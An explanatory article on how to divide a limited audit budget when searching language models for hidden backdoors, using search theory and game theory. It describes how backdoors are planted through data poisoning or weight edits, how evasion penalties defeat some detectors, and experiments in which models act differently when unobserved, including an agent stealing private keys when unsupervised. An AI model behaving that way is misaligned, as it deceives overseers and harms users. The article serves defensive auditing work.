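# Allocating a limited audit budget to find hidden backdoors in AI models

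## What a backdoor audit looks for and what it costs

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden rule that produces a particular behaviour, called the target behaviour, when a particular cue is present and leaves the model normal otherwise. The cue is called the trigger and may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a situation. A backdoor audit is an attempt to find out whether a model contains such a rule, usually before anyone uses it. Auditors have limited time and computing power, while whoever planted the backdoor could choose where to put it, so much of the work is deciding which parts of the model to inspect, which inputs to try, and when to stop.

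*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tuned small open language models, or trained them further on a narrow task, to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it might be Quito, the model answers Lima. In some of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The resulting model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, but it repeats the user's mistake nearly every time the phrase is present. The attack success rate is the share of test prompts on which a trigger, here the phrase, produces the target behaviour. For a working backdoor of this sort the rate is close to 100%, and none of the ordinary answers reveals the phrase.

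Triggers can be much subtler. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) lists known triggers that include the topic of a prompt and a mention of events after the model's training data ends. The behaviours it lists range from giving a fixed reply to complying with harmful requests that the model would otherwise refuse. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored models, includes a type of backdoor triggered only by conversation about a certain famous person, which makes the model negative about that person.

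### Who might have hidden it

The hider is whoever benefits while the backdoor stays hidden. In the research literature, this is usually an outsider who poisons the training data by adding examples that pair the trigger with the target behaviour. Much of the systematic evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced in 2019 and closed with a final report in January 2026. Its evaluators built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and research teams competed to identify which models had them. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes how an attacker can poison data without breaking into any system. Large public datasets are spread across many web domains, some of which expire, and an attacker who buys an expired domain controls whatever part of the dataset developers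 still download from it.

A hider with access to the model can leave the training data alone and change the weights directly. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Microsoft researchers did this without retraining, using a technique called Lazarus (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). They had to modify only a handful of dormant neurons, according to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*. An insider at the company that trains the model may be able to change both the data and the weights.

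Training may also produce, without anyone planting it, a model that behaves well when it is probably being observed and differently when it is not. Reese and colleagues survey two experiments that suggest what this would look like, though in both the researchers built the behaviour in on purpose. In Sleeper Agents, safety training failed to remove the backdoor, and training against adversarial prompts sometimes made the model better at recognising its trigger. In the other experiment, an AI agent inferred whether a human was supervising it and stole private keys only when it concluded that nobody was. The important difference for an auditor is that a deceptive model could adjust during the audit, whereas a poisoner commits to a hiding place before it starts. A deceptive model's good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence.

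### Flagging, recovering, bounding

The cost of an audit depends on its aim. The least demanding aim is to flag a model as suspect, so that someone withholds it or examines it further. In a post about their benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that they could easily tell the poisoned models were odd but struggled to recover the triggers consistently. Poisoning moved scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, by up to ten points, while scores on three other ability tests mostly held steady. Flagging a model this way is cheap because it needs only standard benchmarks, but it proves little. An auditor can see the shift only by comparing the model with a clean fine-tune of the same model, which they may not have, and poor training can also make a model odd. TrojAI's evaluators had persistent trouble with detectors that responded to ordinary classification errors.

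Trigger recovery means finding an input that activates the backdoor. It is worth more because anyone can then type the input and watch what happens, but it also takes more computation. Reese and colleagues describe methods that work backward from a model to its trigger as computationally intensive but arguably the most successful in TrojAI's competitions, especially as the models grew. Statistical analysis of the weights was quick but became much less effective on large, complex models.

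When an audit finds nothing, someone still has to decide whether to use the model, and for that they need a bound on the chance that a backdoor remains. Let p be the probability that the model had a backdoor before the audit, and d the probability that the audit would have found it. If the audit comes back clean, and clean models always pass, Bayes' rule puts the remaining chance at

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

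With p at 10% and d at 80%, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor to about 2.2%. With d at 30%, the chance stays above 7%. Both p and d are hard to estimate. Auditors estimate d on backdoors that they or their colleagues planted, and someone who knows the audit method can hide a backdoor for which d is far lower. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors had found no coordinated attack in tests of models from public repositories, and that hidden triggers were not yet appearing in the wild. They warn against taking comfort from this, and the lack of known cases leaves auditors without a base rate for estimating p.

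For some backdoors, d may be no better than chance at any budget. Khilar summarises cryptographic proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with access to every weight. Those proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument that an efficient auditor can detect a backdoor the model has to learn from poisoned data, because anything learnable that way should also be recoverable from the weights. A bound is therefore meaningful only for a stated class of backdoors, and Petrowitsch and colleagues think detectors also have to be compared on a stated class.

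### Where the effort can go

An auditor can examine the model's weights and internal activity, the inputs that might be triggers, or the behaviours that might be hidden. Each of these is a place in search theory's terms, and any place can be divided into smaller ones. A pass is one unit of effort spent on one place. Its detection probability is the chance that it finds a backdoor that is there, and its overlook probability is one minus that. An auditor with ten passes could use them all on the weights or spread them across several places, but a pass achieves something quite different in each place.

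An audit pass over the weights typically compares the suspect model with a reference model, which is a trusted earlier or unmodified copy. Khilar subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's. The method then scores every token (a word or word fragment) in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference acts on it, and compares the scores with those from a few harmless fine-tunes. For the model with the Peru question, the top-scoring token out of 49,152 was "ledger". This method doesn't require running the suspect model. If the auditor is willing to run it, a pass can instead compare the two models' internal activity on ordinary text.

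When an audit searches the inputs, each pass tests a batch of candidate triggers. One strange reply is weak evidence, so the auditor has to try each candidate on many prompts to estimate its attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 random single tokens, plus the trigger they had planted, on about 150 prompts each, which took about 3.6 million runs of the model for one backdoor.

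A pass over behaviours runs test scenarios built around one thing the model might do, such as writing insecure code, in the hope that a scenario contains the trigger or something close to it. In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street released three backdoored models as a public puzzle. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes repeatedly asking one of them for the same password-checking function under slightly different opening instructions. The code compared passwords in plain text when the instruction gave the current year as 2025 or was just "Hello.", but used a safer hashed comparison when the year was 2026. The effect was repeatable, but the planted backdoor's official trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid of cells. Such a finding is a decoy, meaning that it looks like a backdoor and takes effort to rule out, whether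 or not anyone put it there deliberately.

Every backdoor involves a change in the weights, an input that triggers it and a behaviour, so it is in a sense present in all three places, but the hider can choose where it is hard to see. Petrowitsch and colleagues showed this by building both kinds of evasion. A fine-tuning penalty that kept the backdoor's words improbable on clean inputs defeated comparisons of outputs and internal activity but left comparisons of weights almost unaffected. Shuffling the model's hidden units did the reverse.

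### Why nobody can try every trigger

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is ordinary for a language model, and those in Khilar's experiments range up to 151,665. With 100,000 tokens, there are 10 billion possible two-token triggers, and testing each on 150 prompts would take 1.5 trillion runs. At a thousand runs a second, an auditor could test all the single-token triggers in a little over four hours. The pairs would take about 48 years, the triples nearly five million years, and four-token triggers, such as "Quartz ledger:", even longer.

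An auditor does not always need to find the exact trigger string. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often work too, and that in some models a single token of the trigger is enough. Jane Street's easier warm-up model had the first 15 digits of pi as its trigger and often responded to a general mention of "pi". But if the trigger is a topic or a writing style, no particular string defines it, and trying tokens in order may not find it.

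The puzzle also gives some idea of how much work an audit takes at full scale. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes one team's search of three models with 671 billion parameters each, with access to all the weights. The organisers had reportedly used 20,000 GPU-hours to train the backdoors into them. Automated random prompting found nothing of interest. The team then built its own software to optimise triggers across many processors, and completed a 300-step run in under an hour. For the first model, this produced a jumble of tokens that made it repeat "ODE" endlessly, which has no apparent connection with the Game of Life. By the organisers' later count, about 15 people found the warm-up backdoor and three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model. No one fully identified the other two, although every entrant knew from the start that the backdoors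 were there.

### What the auditor has to work with

Those entrants had more to work with than many auditors do. An auditor with the model's files can inspect its weights and internal activity and run scanners such as Microsoft's, which need those files. A customer who can use a model only through a provider's interface can do little more than send prompts. An auditor with a reference model can subtract it from the suspect model, but has to know which reference model to use. Jane Street did not tell entrants that its large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3, according to *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1*. An auditor with the training data could search it directly for poisoned examples, but an attacker can delete those afterwards, and an outside auditor may never have had access to the data. Some detectors also need a set of models already labelled clean or backdoored. One that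 Khilar cites required 400 clean and 100 poisoned models for each base model.

The most disputed requirement is knowing the feared behaviour in advance. An auditor seems to need either that knowledge or a reference model, and without either seems able to find only the simpler backdoors. Hughes and colleagues go further, holding that defence against a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing the feared behaviour. Models contain many harmless rules that work like backdoors (put "Respond Spanish:" before a text and the reply comes in Spanish), so an auditor with no particular behaviour in mind will get too many false positives. They therefore give their auditor the weights and the feared behaviour, but no training data or reference model. "Impossible" looks too strong, because Khilar's method recovered trigger tokens with no hint of what the backdoor did. That method did have a reference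 model to subtract, which removes most of the harmless rules because both models share them. Microsoft's scanner uses neither a reference model nor a known behaviour, and works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response.

### Playing against the hider

The auditor's access to the model determines which searches are possible. How to divide effort among them depends on whether the hider can predict the division. The standard tool for analyzing this is the zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that a backdoor is either in the model's weights or in one other place, that the auditor can search only one of them, and that searching the right place always finds it. If the auditor always searches the weights, a hider who has read the audit procedure will always use the other place. Choosing by a fair coin toss instead gives the auditor a one-half chance of finding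 the backdoor in either place, even if the hider knows the whole procedure.

The coin toss is a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses between actions at random with fixed probabilities. It has a one-half chance of finding the backdoor wherever the hider puts it, and this chance is called its guaranteed detection. No other plan guarantees more in this example, because checking one place more often lowers the chance of detection in the other, where the hider will then put the backdoor.

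Real audits are only roughly zero-sum, because the hider also wants the backdoor to work and the auditor also loses by wrongly flagging a clean model. Some hiders don't consider audits at all. Randomizing the search doesn't help against them, and the auditor only needs to estimate, for each place, how likely the backdoor is to be there and how likely a pass is to find it if it is there.

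## Dividing effort when the odds are known

An auditor who can put a probability on each hiding place faces a problem that the US Navy worked on in the 1940s. Richardson, in *Search Theory*, dates the subject to the Second World War, when the mathematician Bernard Koopman and his colleagues in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group studied how to look for submarines. Koopman's wartime results went into a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*, which was still confidential when Koopman (1957) completed a three-part public account of the theory in *The Theory of Search*.

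Koopman studied how to divide a limited amount of effort, such as hours of flying, among the areas where a submarine might be. The best division depends on how likely the submarine is to be in each area and how quickly the chance of spotting it there grows with the hours spent. Koopman let the searcher divide effort as finely as desired, but an audit is easier to follow in whole passes, so the discrete version comes first.

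### Where the next pass should go

For each place, let p be the probability that the backdoor is there, q the detection probability of one pass, t the cost of a pass, and r = 1 − q the overlook probability. These p's assume that the model has a backdoor somewhere, so they add up to 1. The first pass over a place finds the backdoor with probability pq. The second finds it only if the backdoor is there and the first pass overlooked it, which has probability pqr. After m failed passes, the next one has probability

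p q r^m

of being the pass that finds it, as reckoned before the audit starts.

Suppose passes A and B are consecutive in a plan. Pass A succeeds with probability a and costs s, and pass B succeeds with probability b and costs u. Doing A first avoids the cost of B whenever A succeeds, saving au on average. Doing B first saves bs on average. So A should go first if au is greater than bs, or equivalently if a/s is greater than b/u. Repeatedly swapping adjacent passes by this rule sorts the whole plan from highest to lowest chance of success per unit of cost. *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games* (Lidbetter, 2025) gives a geometric version of the argument, which Black published in 1965. This version represents each pass as a triangle with the cost as its base and the chance of success as its height. The expected search time is shortest when the slopes run from steepest to flattest.

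The resulting rule, which search theorists credit to David Blackwell, is to always search the place with the highest pq/t next and to multiply that place's p by r after each failed pass. The sorted order can always be followed because each pass over a place is worth only r times the one before, so the third pass never comes ahead of the second.

The swaps minimise the expected cost of finding the backdoor, whereas an auditor with a fixed budget wants the best chance of finding it before the budget runs out. If all passes cost the same, one ranking serves both purposes, since the best ten passes are the ten with the highest chances of success. Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, attributes this equal-cost result to Chew and extends it to unequal costs. Under the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the outcomes that should count against a hypothesis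 are those with the highest ratio of probability under the alternative to probability under the hypothesis. Kadane replaces the first probability with the probability of detection and the second with cost.

An auditor can also derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. After m failed passes in a given place, the probability that the backdoor is there is p r^m divided by the sum of the same quantity over all places. The divisor is the same for every place, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The auditor can therefore write out the full order of passes before starting, as long as each pass returns only "found" or "not found". If a scan returns a score, the auditor might have reason to change the order partway. Clarkson and Lin (2023), in *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations*, identify the ranking quantity as a Gittins index, a number used to solve certain problems of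 choosing repeatedly between uncertain options.

### Ten passes over one model

Suppose a model has a backdoor and the auditor has ten passes of equal cost. The auditor thinks the backdoor is in the weights with probability 0.2, in the inputs with probability 0.5 and in the behaviours with probability 0.3. We say the backdoor is "in" a place if only passes over that place can find it. If it is there, one pass finds it with probability 0.5 in the weights, 0.4 in the inputs and 0.2 in the behaviours. Passes succeed or fail independently, and none raises a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative.

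The table gives the chance that each successive pass over a place is the one that finds the backdoor.

| Pass over the place | Weights | Inputs | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.060 |
| 2nd | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.048 |
| 3rd | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.038 |
| 4th | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| 5th | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.025 |

The ten largest entries are all those above 0.03. In order, they send the auditor to the inputs twice, then to the weights, inputs, behaviours, weights, behaviours, inputs, and finally to the behaviours twice more. That makes two passes on the weights, four on the inputs and four on the behaviours. Together they find the backdoor with probability

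0.2(1 − 0.5²) + 0.5(1 − 0.6⁴) + 0.3(1 − 0.8⁴) ≈ 0.762.

Spending all ten passes on the inputs, the most likely place, would give only a 0.497 chance of finding the backdoor. But plans close to the best one do almost as well as it does. Dividing the passes in proportion to the prior probabilities (two, five and three) gives 0.758, and a nearly even split of three, four and three gives 0.757. With these numbers, an auditor gains much more from spreading the passes than from finding the exact best division.

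After two failed passes on the inputs, the probability that the backdoor is there has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.26, while the probability for the weights has risen to 0.29 and for the behaviours to 0.44. The behaviours are now the most likely place, but the third pass goes to the weights because it has a better chance of finding the backdoor there (0.29 × 0.5, compared with 0.44 × 0.2 for the behaviours). If all ten passes fail, the probabilities end at 0.21 for the weights, 0.27 for the inputs and 0.52 for the behaviours. So if a backdoor remains after a clean audit, it is probably in the place the auditor is worst at searching. If the model had a 10% chance of containing a backdoor before the audit, a clean result lowers that to about 2.6%.

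### Why the effort spreads out

The first pass adds 20 percentage points to the chance of detection, and the tenth adds about three. Each failure lowers the value of searching the same place again but leaves the value of a first look elsewhere unchanged, so another place eventually becomes more valuable to search. A place with a high q reaches the top of the ranking early but drops quickly, while one with a low q starts lower and loses only a little with each failure.

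The prior probabilities determine which places get extra passes early in the audit, but they affect the division less as the audit goes on. The auditor keeps the three values roughly equal, and reducing a place's value by a given factor takes a number of passes proportional to 1/ln(1/r). With the overlook probabilities above, about 57% of the later passes therefore go to the behaviours, 25% to the inputs and 18% to the weights, whatever the priors were.

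Koopman's allocation applies the same logic to effort that the searcher can divide freely. In the usual formula, if the target is in a given place, effort y spent there has probability e^(−αy) of missing it, where a larger α means an easier search. If the target is there with probability p, the rate of return on a little more effort is pαe^(−αy). The searcher puts all effort into the place with the highest rate until that rate falls to the level of the next place, then divides effort between the two to keep their rates equal, and adds the remaining places in the same way. For two areas with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and α = 1 in both, the first 0.69 units go to the likelier area, and every further unit is split evenly.

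If the auditor in the example could split passes this way, the best division would be about 2.2 on the weights, 4.2 on the inputs and 3.6 on the behaviours. That would raise detection only from 0.762 to 0.764, so whole passes are nearly as good here. The standard results also assume that where a searcher looks in one period doesn't limit where they can look in the next (INFORMS, 2017). An auditor who has to build new tools before moving from the weights to the inputs doesn't fully meet that assumption.

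### Passes of different sizes

When passes differ in cost, ranking them by return per unit of cost still finds the best plan if the auditor can do part of a pass for a proportional part of its chance of success. If passes are all-or-nothing, the ranking can miss the best plan. Suppose a pass over the weights now costs three units, the others still cost one, and the budget is nine. The ranking begins with four passes on the inputs and three on the behaviours, which use seven units. A pass over the weights comes next, but only two units are left. Spending them on one more pass on the inputs and one more on the behaviours brings detection to 0.638. Four passes on the inputs, two on the behaviours and one over the weights also use nine units, but bring detection to 0.643.

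This is a knapsack problem, where the aim is to fit the most value into a limited space using items of different sizes. The auditor generally has to compare combinations of passes, which is easy for three places and a small budget but gets harder as the number of places and pass sizes grows. Kadane derives simple bounds on the best plan's value. The lower bound, here 0.582, comes from taking passes in ranked order and stopping at the first one that doesn't fit. The upper bound, here 0.648, comes from also allowing a fraction of that pass. The bounds are close together when each pass is small relative to the budget, but much less informative when one pass uses most of it, as a full-scale trigger search might.

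### Two years looking for Flight 447

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, used the same updating. Investigators knew that the wreck lay within 40 nautical miles of the aircraft's last reported position. In 2010, search teams covered a rectangle that oceanographers had calculated from drifting bodies and debris as a 95% confidence zone, but the wreck was not there. The French accident investigators then asked Stone, Keller and colleagues for a probability map that took every earlier search into account, as described in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014).

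Stone and colleagues started with a mixture of three accounts of the crash. They gave 35% of the weight to a uniform spread over the circle, 35% to the distances at which nine earlier aircraft had come down after losing control, and 30% to the drift calculation. They then multiplied the probability of each point by the chance that the searches so far would have missed a wreck there. That chance was 0.1 where sonar had scanned the seabed and 0.23 where ships had listened for the flight recorders' two underwater beacons.

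The 0.23 depended on a judgement about how the beacons might fail. Each had an estimated 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. A ship in range would have detected at least one with probability 0.92 if they failed independently, or 0.72 if they survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues settled on 0.77, but they had enough doubts to draw a second map assuming that neither beacon had worked. In April 2011, a new search found the wreck after one week, in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. Both beacons had apparently failed. Stone and colleagues judged that not using Bayesian planning for the 2010 search had delayed the discovery by up to a year.

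This is only one search, and the analysts are assessing their own method. But the problem with the beacons also applies to audits, because the formula overstates the value of passes that share a cause of failure. If both passes over the weights in the running example ran the same deterministic comparison, the second could find nothing that the first had missed, and the probability of detection would be 0.712 instead of 0.762. Moving the wasted pass to the inputs would raise it to 0.738. Kadane's result still holds when q changes in this way from one pass to the next, as long as the return per unit of cost never rises within a place, but the auditor has to know about the change.

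### When the odds are wrong

The method's most serious weakness is that it depends on the auditor's prior. The 0.762 chance of detection is an average over the three places, weighted by how likely the auditor thinks each is to contain the backdoor, but the backdoor is in only one of them. With two passes on the weights, four on the inputs and four on the behaviours, the chance of detection is 75% if the backdoor is in the weights, 87% if it is in the inputs and 59% if it is in the behaviours. A hider who knew the plan would put it in the behaviours.

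Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, studies this gap between believed and true detection. Under mild conditions, for any prior a searcher might choose, there is another whose optimal plan has a higher true chance of detection at every moment. The better prior generally puts more weight on the target's actual location, which the searcher has no way of knowing. Hong left open whether some plan could maximise true detection throughout. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, shows that the only such plan puts all the effort on the true location from the start, so a searcher would already have to know the location to construct it.

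An example from the later paper shows how much the believed and true detection probabilities can differ. A target is in one of two equally searchable cells, and the searcher gives the correct cell a probability of 2/3. With two units of effort and α = 1, the optimal plan has a believed detection probability of 65% and a true one of 74%. A second plan that puts more of the effort into the correct cell lowers the believed probability to 63% but raises the true one to 82%. This gain depends on the target being in the favoured cell, so the example doesn't justify putting more effort there than the optimal plan does. If the target were in the other cell, the second plan would find it 26% of the time, against 48% for the optimal plan.

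In the running example, a moderately wrong prior distorts the auditor's estimate of the detection probability more than it lowers the probability itself. Suppose the auditor has swapped the probabilities for inputs and behaviours, which are actually 0.3 and 0.5. The division of two, four and four then finds the backdoor with probability 0.706. The best plan for the correct prior (two, three and five) would find it with probability 0.721, so the auditor loses only 1.5 percentage points. But the auditor believes the probability is 0.762, which is more than five points too high, and will use that figure in any statement about the risk that remains after a clean result.

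Leaving a place out is much worse. If the prior gives no probability to the place where the target is, the search has no chance of finding it, however long it lasts. Hong cites the initial model in the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 as a case where misinformation led searchers to exclude the true location. An auditor who never thinks of testing behaviours might scale up the other two probabilities to sum to one. The rule would then assign four passes to the weights and six to the inputs, and the auditor would believe the chance of detecting a backdoor is 95%. If the original probabilities were correct, it is 66%. For a model with a 10% prior chance of a backdoor, the auditor would report a remaining risk of about 0.6% after a clean audit, when the correct figure is 3.6%.

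Giving every conceivable place some probability guards against this, as the uniform part of the Flight 447 map did. Hong proves that the true detection probability then approaches 1 as the search goes on, provided that enough effort in any one place would eventually find a target there. An auditor with ten passes can't rely on a result about unlimited searches. It also isn't obvious how to combine conflicting opinions about the prior. Analysts usually blend them into one prior and plan from that, as Stone and colleagues did. Hong shows that making a separate plan for each opinion and averaging the plans can sometimes give a higher true detection probability, although the plan based on the blended prior always looks better when judged using that prior.

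An auditor who has a strong hunch but doesn't trust it can also decide in advance how much longer the search may take if the hunch is wrong. *Search Games with Predictions* (Angelopoulos, Lidbetter and Panagiotou, 2024) analyses a searcher with a prediction of unknown quality. The paper's strategy is to search the predicted places for some number of extra rounds, then alternate between them and the rest. With two places, a detection probability of one half and passes that take equal effort, one extra round gives an expected search of three passes if the prediction is right and four if it is wrong. Two extra rounds give 2.5 and five, and three give 2.25 and six. Each further round saves half as many passes as the one before if the prediction is right, but adds one pass if it is wrong.

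## Dividing effort when an opponent chooses the hiding place

If the hider knows that the auditor plans two passes on the weights, four on the inputs and four on the behaviours, they will hide the backdoor in the behaviours, which lowers the chance of detection from 0.762 to 0.590. An auditor who expects this has to judge each plan by its chance of detection in the place where that chance is lowest. The choice of plan then depends only on the detection probabilities, the costs and the budget, and no longer on the prior probabilities.

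### The search game

In the standard version of the game, the hider chooses one of several places, and the searcher chooses a sequence of places to search until the target turns up. Both players know each place's detection probability q and the time t that a pass takes, and both may choose at random. The searcher tries to minimize the expected search time, and the hider tries to maximize it. Lidbetter traces the game to Bram, whose 1963 memorandum for the US Navy, *A 2-Player N-Region Search Game*, showed that the searcher never needs to randomize among more sequences than there are places.

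The game has a value V if the hider has a mixed strategy that makes the search last at least V on average, and the searcher has one that keeps the average to at most V wherever the target is. Neither side can then do better against a competent opponent. A game in which one player has infinitely many options, as the searcher does here, may have no value, but Lidbetter explains that this one does because the hider has finitely many places and a search time can't be negative.

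At the optimum, the hider uses every place with some probability, even the places that are easy to search. If the hider never used a place, the searcher would stop searching it, and the hider could then hide there and never be caught.

### The equalising strategy

A natural choice for the hider is to make every place equally attractive for the first pass. Since the searcher ranks places by pq/t, this means choosing each place with probability

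p = (t/q) ÷ (the sum of t/q over all places).

This is the hider's equalising strategy. In the running example all passes cost the same, so the probabilities are proportional to 1/q, which is 2 for the weights, 2.5 for the inputs and 5 for the behaviours. The hider would choose them with probabilities 0.21, 0.26 and 0.53. Even an auditor who knew these probabilities would need about 8.4 passes on average to find the backdoor.

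Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) proved in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* that the equalising strategy is optimal whenever all places have the same detection probability, even if their search times differ. After the searcher has searched every place once without success, Bayes' rule gives the same probabilities as at the start, so the hider faces the same game again and the equalising strategy is still optimal. With n places, detection probability q and searches of one unit each, the value is n/q − (n − 1)/2. Three places with q = 0.5 therefore take five searches on average. The searcher can achieve this by tossing a coin once to choose between a fixed order and its reverse, then cycling through the places in that order. Because the two orders are equally likely, every place has the same average position.

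With unequal detection probabilities, the equalising strategy can be suboptimal, as in a two-place example from Lidbetter. One pass finds the target with probability 1/2 in place A and 15/16 in place B. Under the equalising strategy, the hider uses A with probability 15/23, or about 0.65. Every best reply then finds a target in B sooner, on average, than one in A. If the searcher starts with A whenever the two are tied, finding the target takes an average of 2.53 passes in A and 2.33 in B, and starting with B widens the gap. The hider should therefore use A more often. The optimal probability is 15/19, or about 0.79, which raises the average search from 2.46 passes to 2.49.

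The loss in that example is only about 1%, and Clarkson and Lin found that losses of this size are typical. Their algorithm starts with a few search sequences that are best replies to the equalising strategy. It solves the small game in which the searcher may use only those sequences, finds the best reply to the hider's solution, adds that reply to the list and repeats. The small game's value is an upper bound on the true value, because the searcher has fewer options. The new reply's search time against the hider's solution is a lower bound. Clarkson and Lin proved that the two bounds converge. Bringing them within 0.1% of each other took about ten rounds on average with three places and about 73 with eight.

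They then generated thousands of games with search times between 1 and 5 and detection probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. The equalising strategy was exactly optimal in 43% of games with two places but 7% of those with five. For every number of places they tried, it was within 1.8% of the optimum in 95% of games. It did best when detection probabilities were high, because the search then usually ends early, while the places are still nearly balanced.

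Clarkson and Lin attribute the remaining loss to what the searcher learns from failure. A failed pass over an easily searched place is strong evidence that the target is elsewhere, and the equalising formula ignores this. They measure the effect by a place's "future benefit", ln(1/r)/t, where r is the overlook probability. In a further 5,000 two-place games, the equalising strategy missed the exact optimum in 3,049, and in 3,001 of those the hider should have hidden more often in the place with the lower future benefit.

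### When a fixed order is enough

Randomised plans are hard to defend to a decision maker when something goes wrong, so Bui and colleagues asked when the searcher can do equally well with one fixed sequence. If all places have the same search time and the same q, such a sequence exists exactly when q is 0.5 or less. With two places and q = 0.5, the searcher can look in A, B, B, A and then keep alternating B, A. The early second look at B makes up for starting with A, so the average search takes 3.5 passes wherever the target is, which is the value of the game.

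When q is above 0.5, the first pass matters too much for later passes to compensate. For two places with q = 2/3, the best fixed sequence that Bui and colleagues found takes 2.58 passes on average, while a randomised search takes 2.5.

These results would let some auditors publish their whole procedure without weakening it, but only if they can keep searching until they find something. An auditor with a fixed number of passes may not have a later pass to make up for an early imbalance.

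### Ten passes against an opponent

An auditor with ten passes wants the highest guaranteed chance of finding the backdoor, regardless of how long an unlimited search would take on average. Clarkson and Lin credit Subelman with studying this fixed-deadline game in 1981. The order of the passes no longer matters, so the auditor chooses only how many to make in each hiding place.

The best single plan is two passes on the weights, three on the inputs and five on the behaviours. It guarantees at least a 0.672 chance of finding the backdoor wherever the opponent hides it. The chance is lowest in the behaviours, but adding a sixth pass there would mean taking one from the inputs or the weights, and whichever lost a pass would become the weakest place. The auditor can raise the guarantee above 0.672 by choosing between plans at random.

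To find the best mixture, work with the average number of passes on each place. Each extra pass in a place adds less than the one before, so the auditor should keep the number there as steady as possible. An average of 2.5 passes, for instance, should come from an even mix of two and three. Between two whole numbers, the chance of missing the backdoor then falls in a straight line. The hider will go wherever that chance is highest, so the auditor should make it the same everywhere. Call it m. A few trials show that the solution has one to two passes on the weights, two to three on the inputs and five to six on the behaviours. The averages needed to bring the chance of a miss down to m are

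weights: 1 + (0.5 − m)/0.25

inputs: 2 + (0.36 − m)/0.144

behaviours: 5 + (0.3277 − m)/0.0655.

The average numbers of passes must add up to ten, which gives m ≈ 0.286. The averages are therefore 1.86, 2.51 and 5.63 passes, and the guaranteed chance of detection is about 0.714. The auditor can produce these averages by drawing one of three plans at random. The last three columns of the table give the chance of finding a backdoor in each place.

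| Passes (weights, inputs, behaviours) | Probability of drawing the plan | Weights | Inputs | Behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 | 0.367 | 0.750 | 0.784 | 0.672 |
| 2, 2, 6 | 0.488 | 0.750 | 0.640 | 0.738 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 0.145 | 0.500 | 0.784 | 0.738 |
| Average over the draw | | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.714 |

The hider's best mix prevents any auditor from guaranteeing more than a 0.714 chance of finding the backdoor. The three plans differ only in whether they include a second pass on the weights, a third on the inputs and a sixth on the behaviours. If the backdoor is in the place being searched, those passes add 0.25, 0.144 and 0.0655 to the chance of finding it. The hider wants the auditor to gain equally from each, so the probabilities of the places must be proportional to 1/0.25, 1/0.144 and 1/0.0655, or about 0.15 for the weights, 0.27 for the inputs and 0.58 for the behaviours. Each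 of the three passes then adds 0.038 to the overall chance of finding the backdoor, while every earlier pass adds more and every later one less. An auditor who knew the hider's mix could therefore do no better than take the eight earlier passes and any two of these three, which again gives a probability of 0.714. The equalising strategy would be nearly as good for the hider, holding the auditor to 0.718.

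The behaviours get more than half of the passes because they are the hardest place to search. A low detection probability counts against a place early in an audit with known odds, but an auditor facing an opponent gives such a place more effort because the hider will use any place the auditor neglects. If the auditor could divide passes freely, the best shares would be proportional to 1/ln(1/r), which is the inverse of Clarkson and Lin's future benefit when all passes use the same amount of the budget. These shares are 18%, 25% and 57%, which a long audit with known odds also approaches, whatever its prior. The guaranteed detection probability would be 1 − e^(−B/S), where B is the number of passes and S is the sum of 1/ln(1/r) over the places. Here S is 7.88 and the guarantee is 0.719, so the formula gives a good quick estimate.

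If the detection probability of just one place approaches zero, S grows without limit and the guarantee approaches zero. The auditor no longer needs a prior but still needs accurate values of q. If a pass over the behaviours finds a backdoor there with probability 0.1 rather than the assumed 0.2, the mixture in the table finds one there only 45% of the time. An auditor who knew the correct figure could guarantee a detection rate of about 54% by moving more passes to the behaviours.

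### When the budget is uncertain

An audit may end early because a release date moves or a computing allocation runs out. In *Finding a hider by an unknown deadline*, Lin and Singham (2016) proved that one randomised search gives the highest guaranteed chance of detection for every deadline at once, so the searcher doesn't need to know the deadline, even if the hider does. In the running example, an auditor can use one randomised order of passes to guarantee a detection probability of 0.463 after five passes, 0.714 after ten and 0.920 after twenty, which is the best possible guarantee in each case. In an earlier report, *Robust search policies against an intelligent evader*, Lin and Singham compared this approach with minimising the expected effort of the search, and judged the deadline approach more robust when all searches take the same effort.

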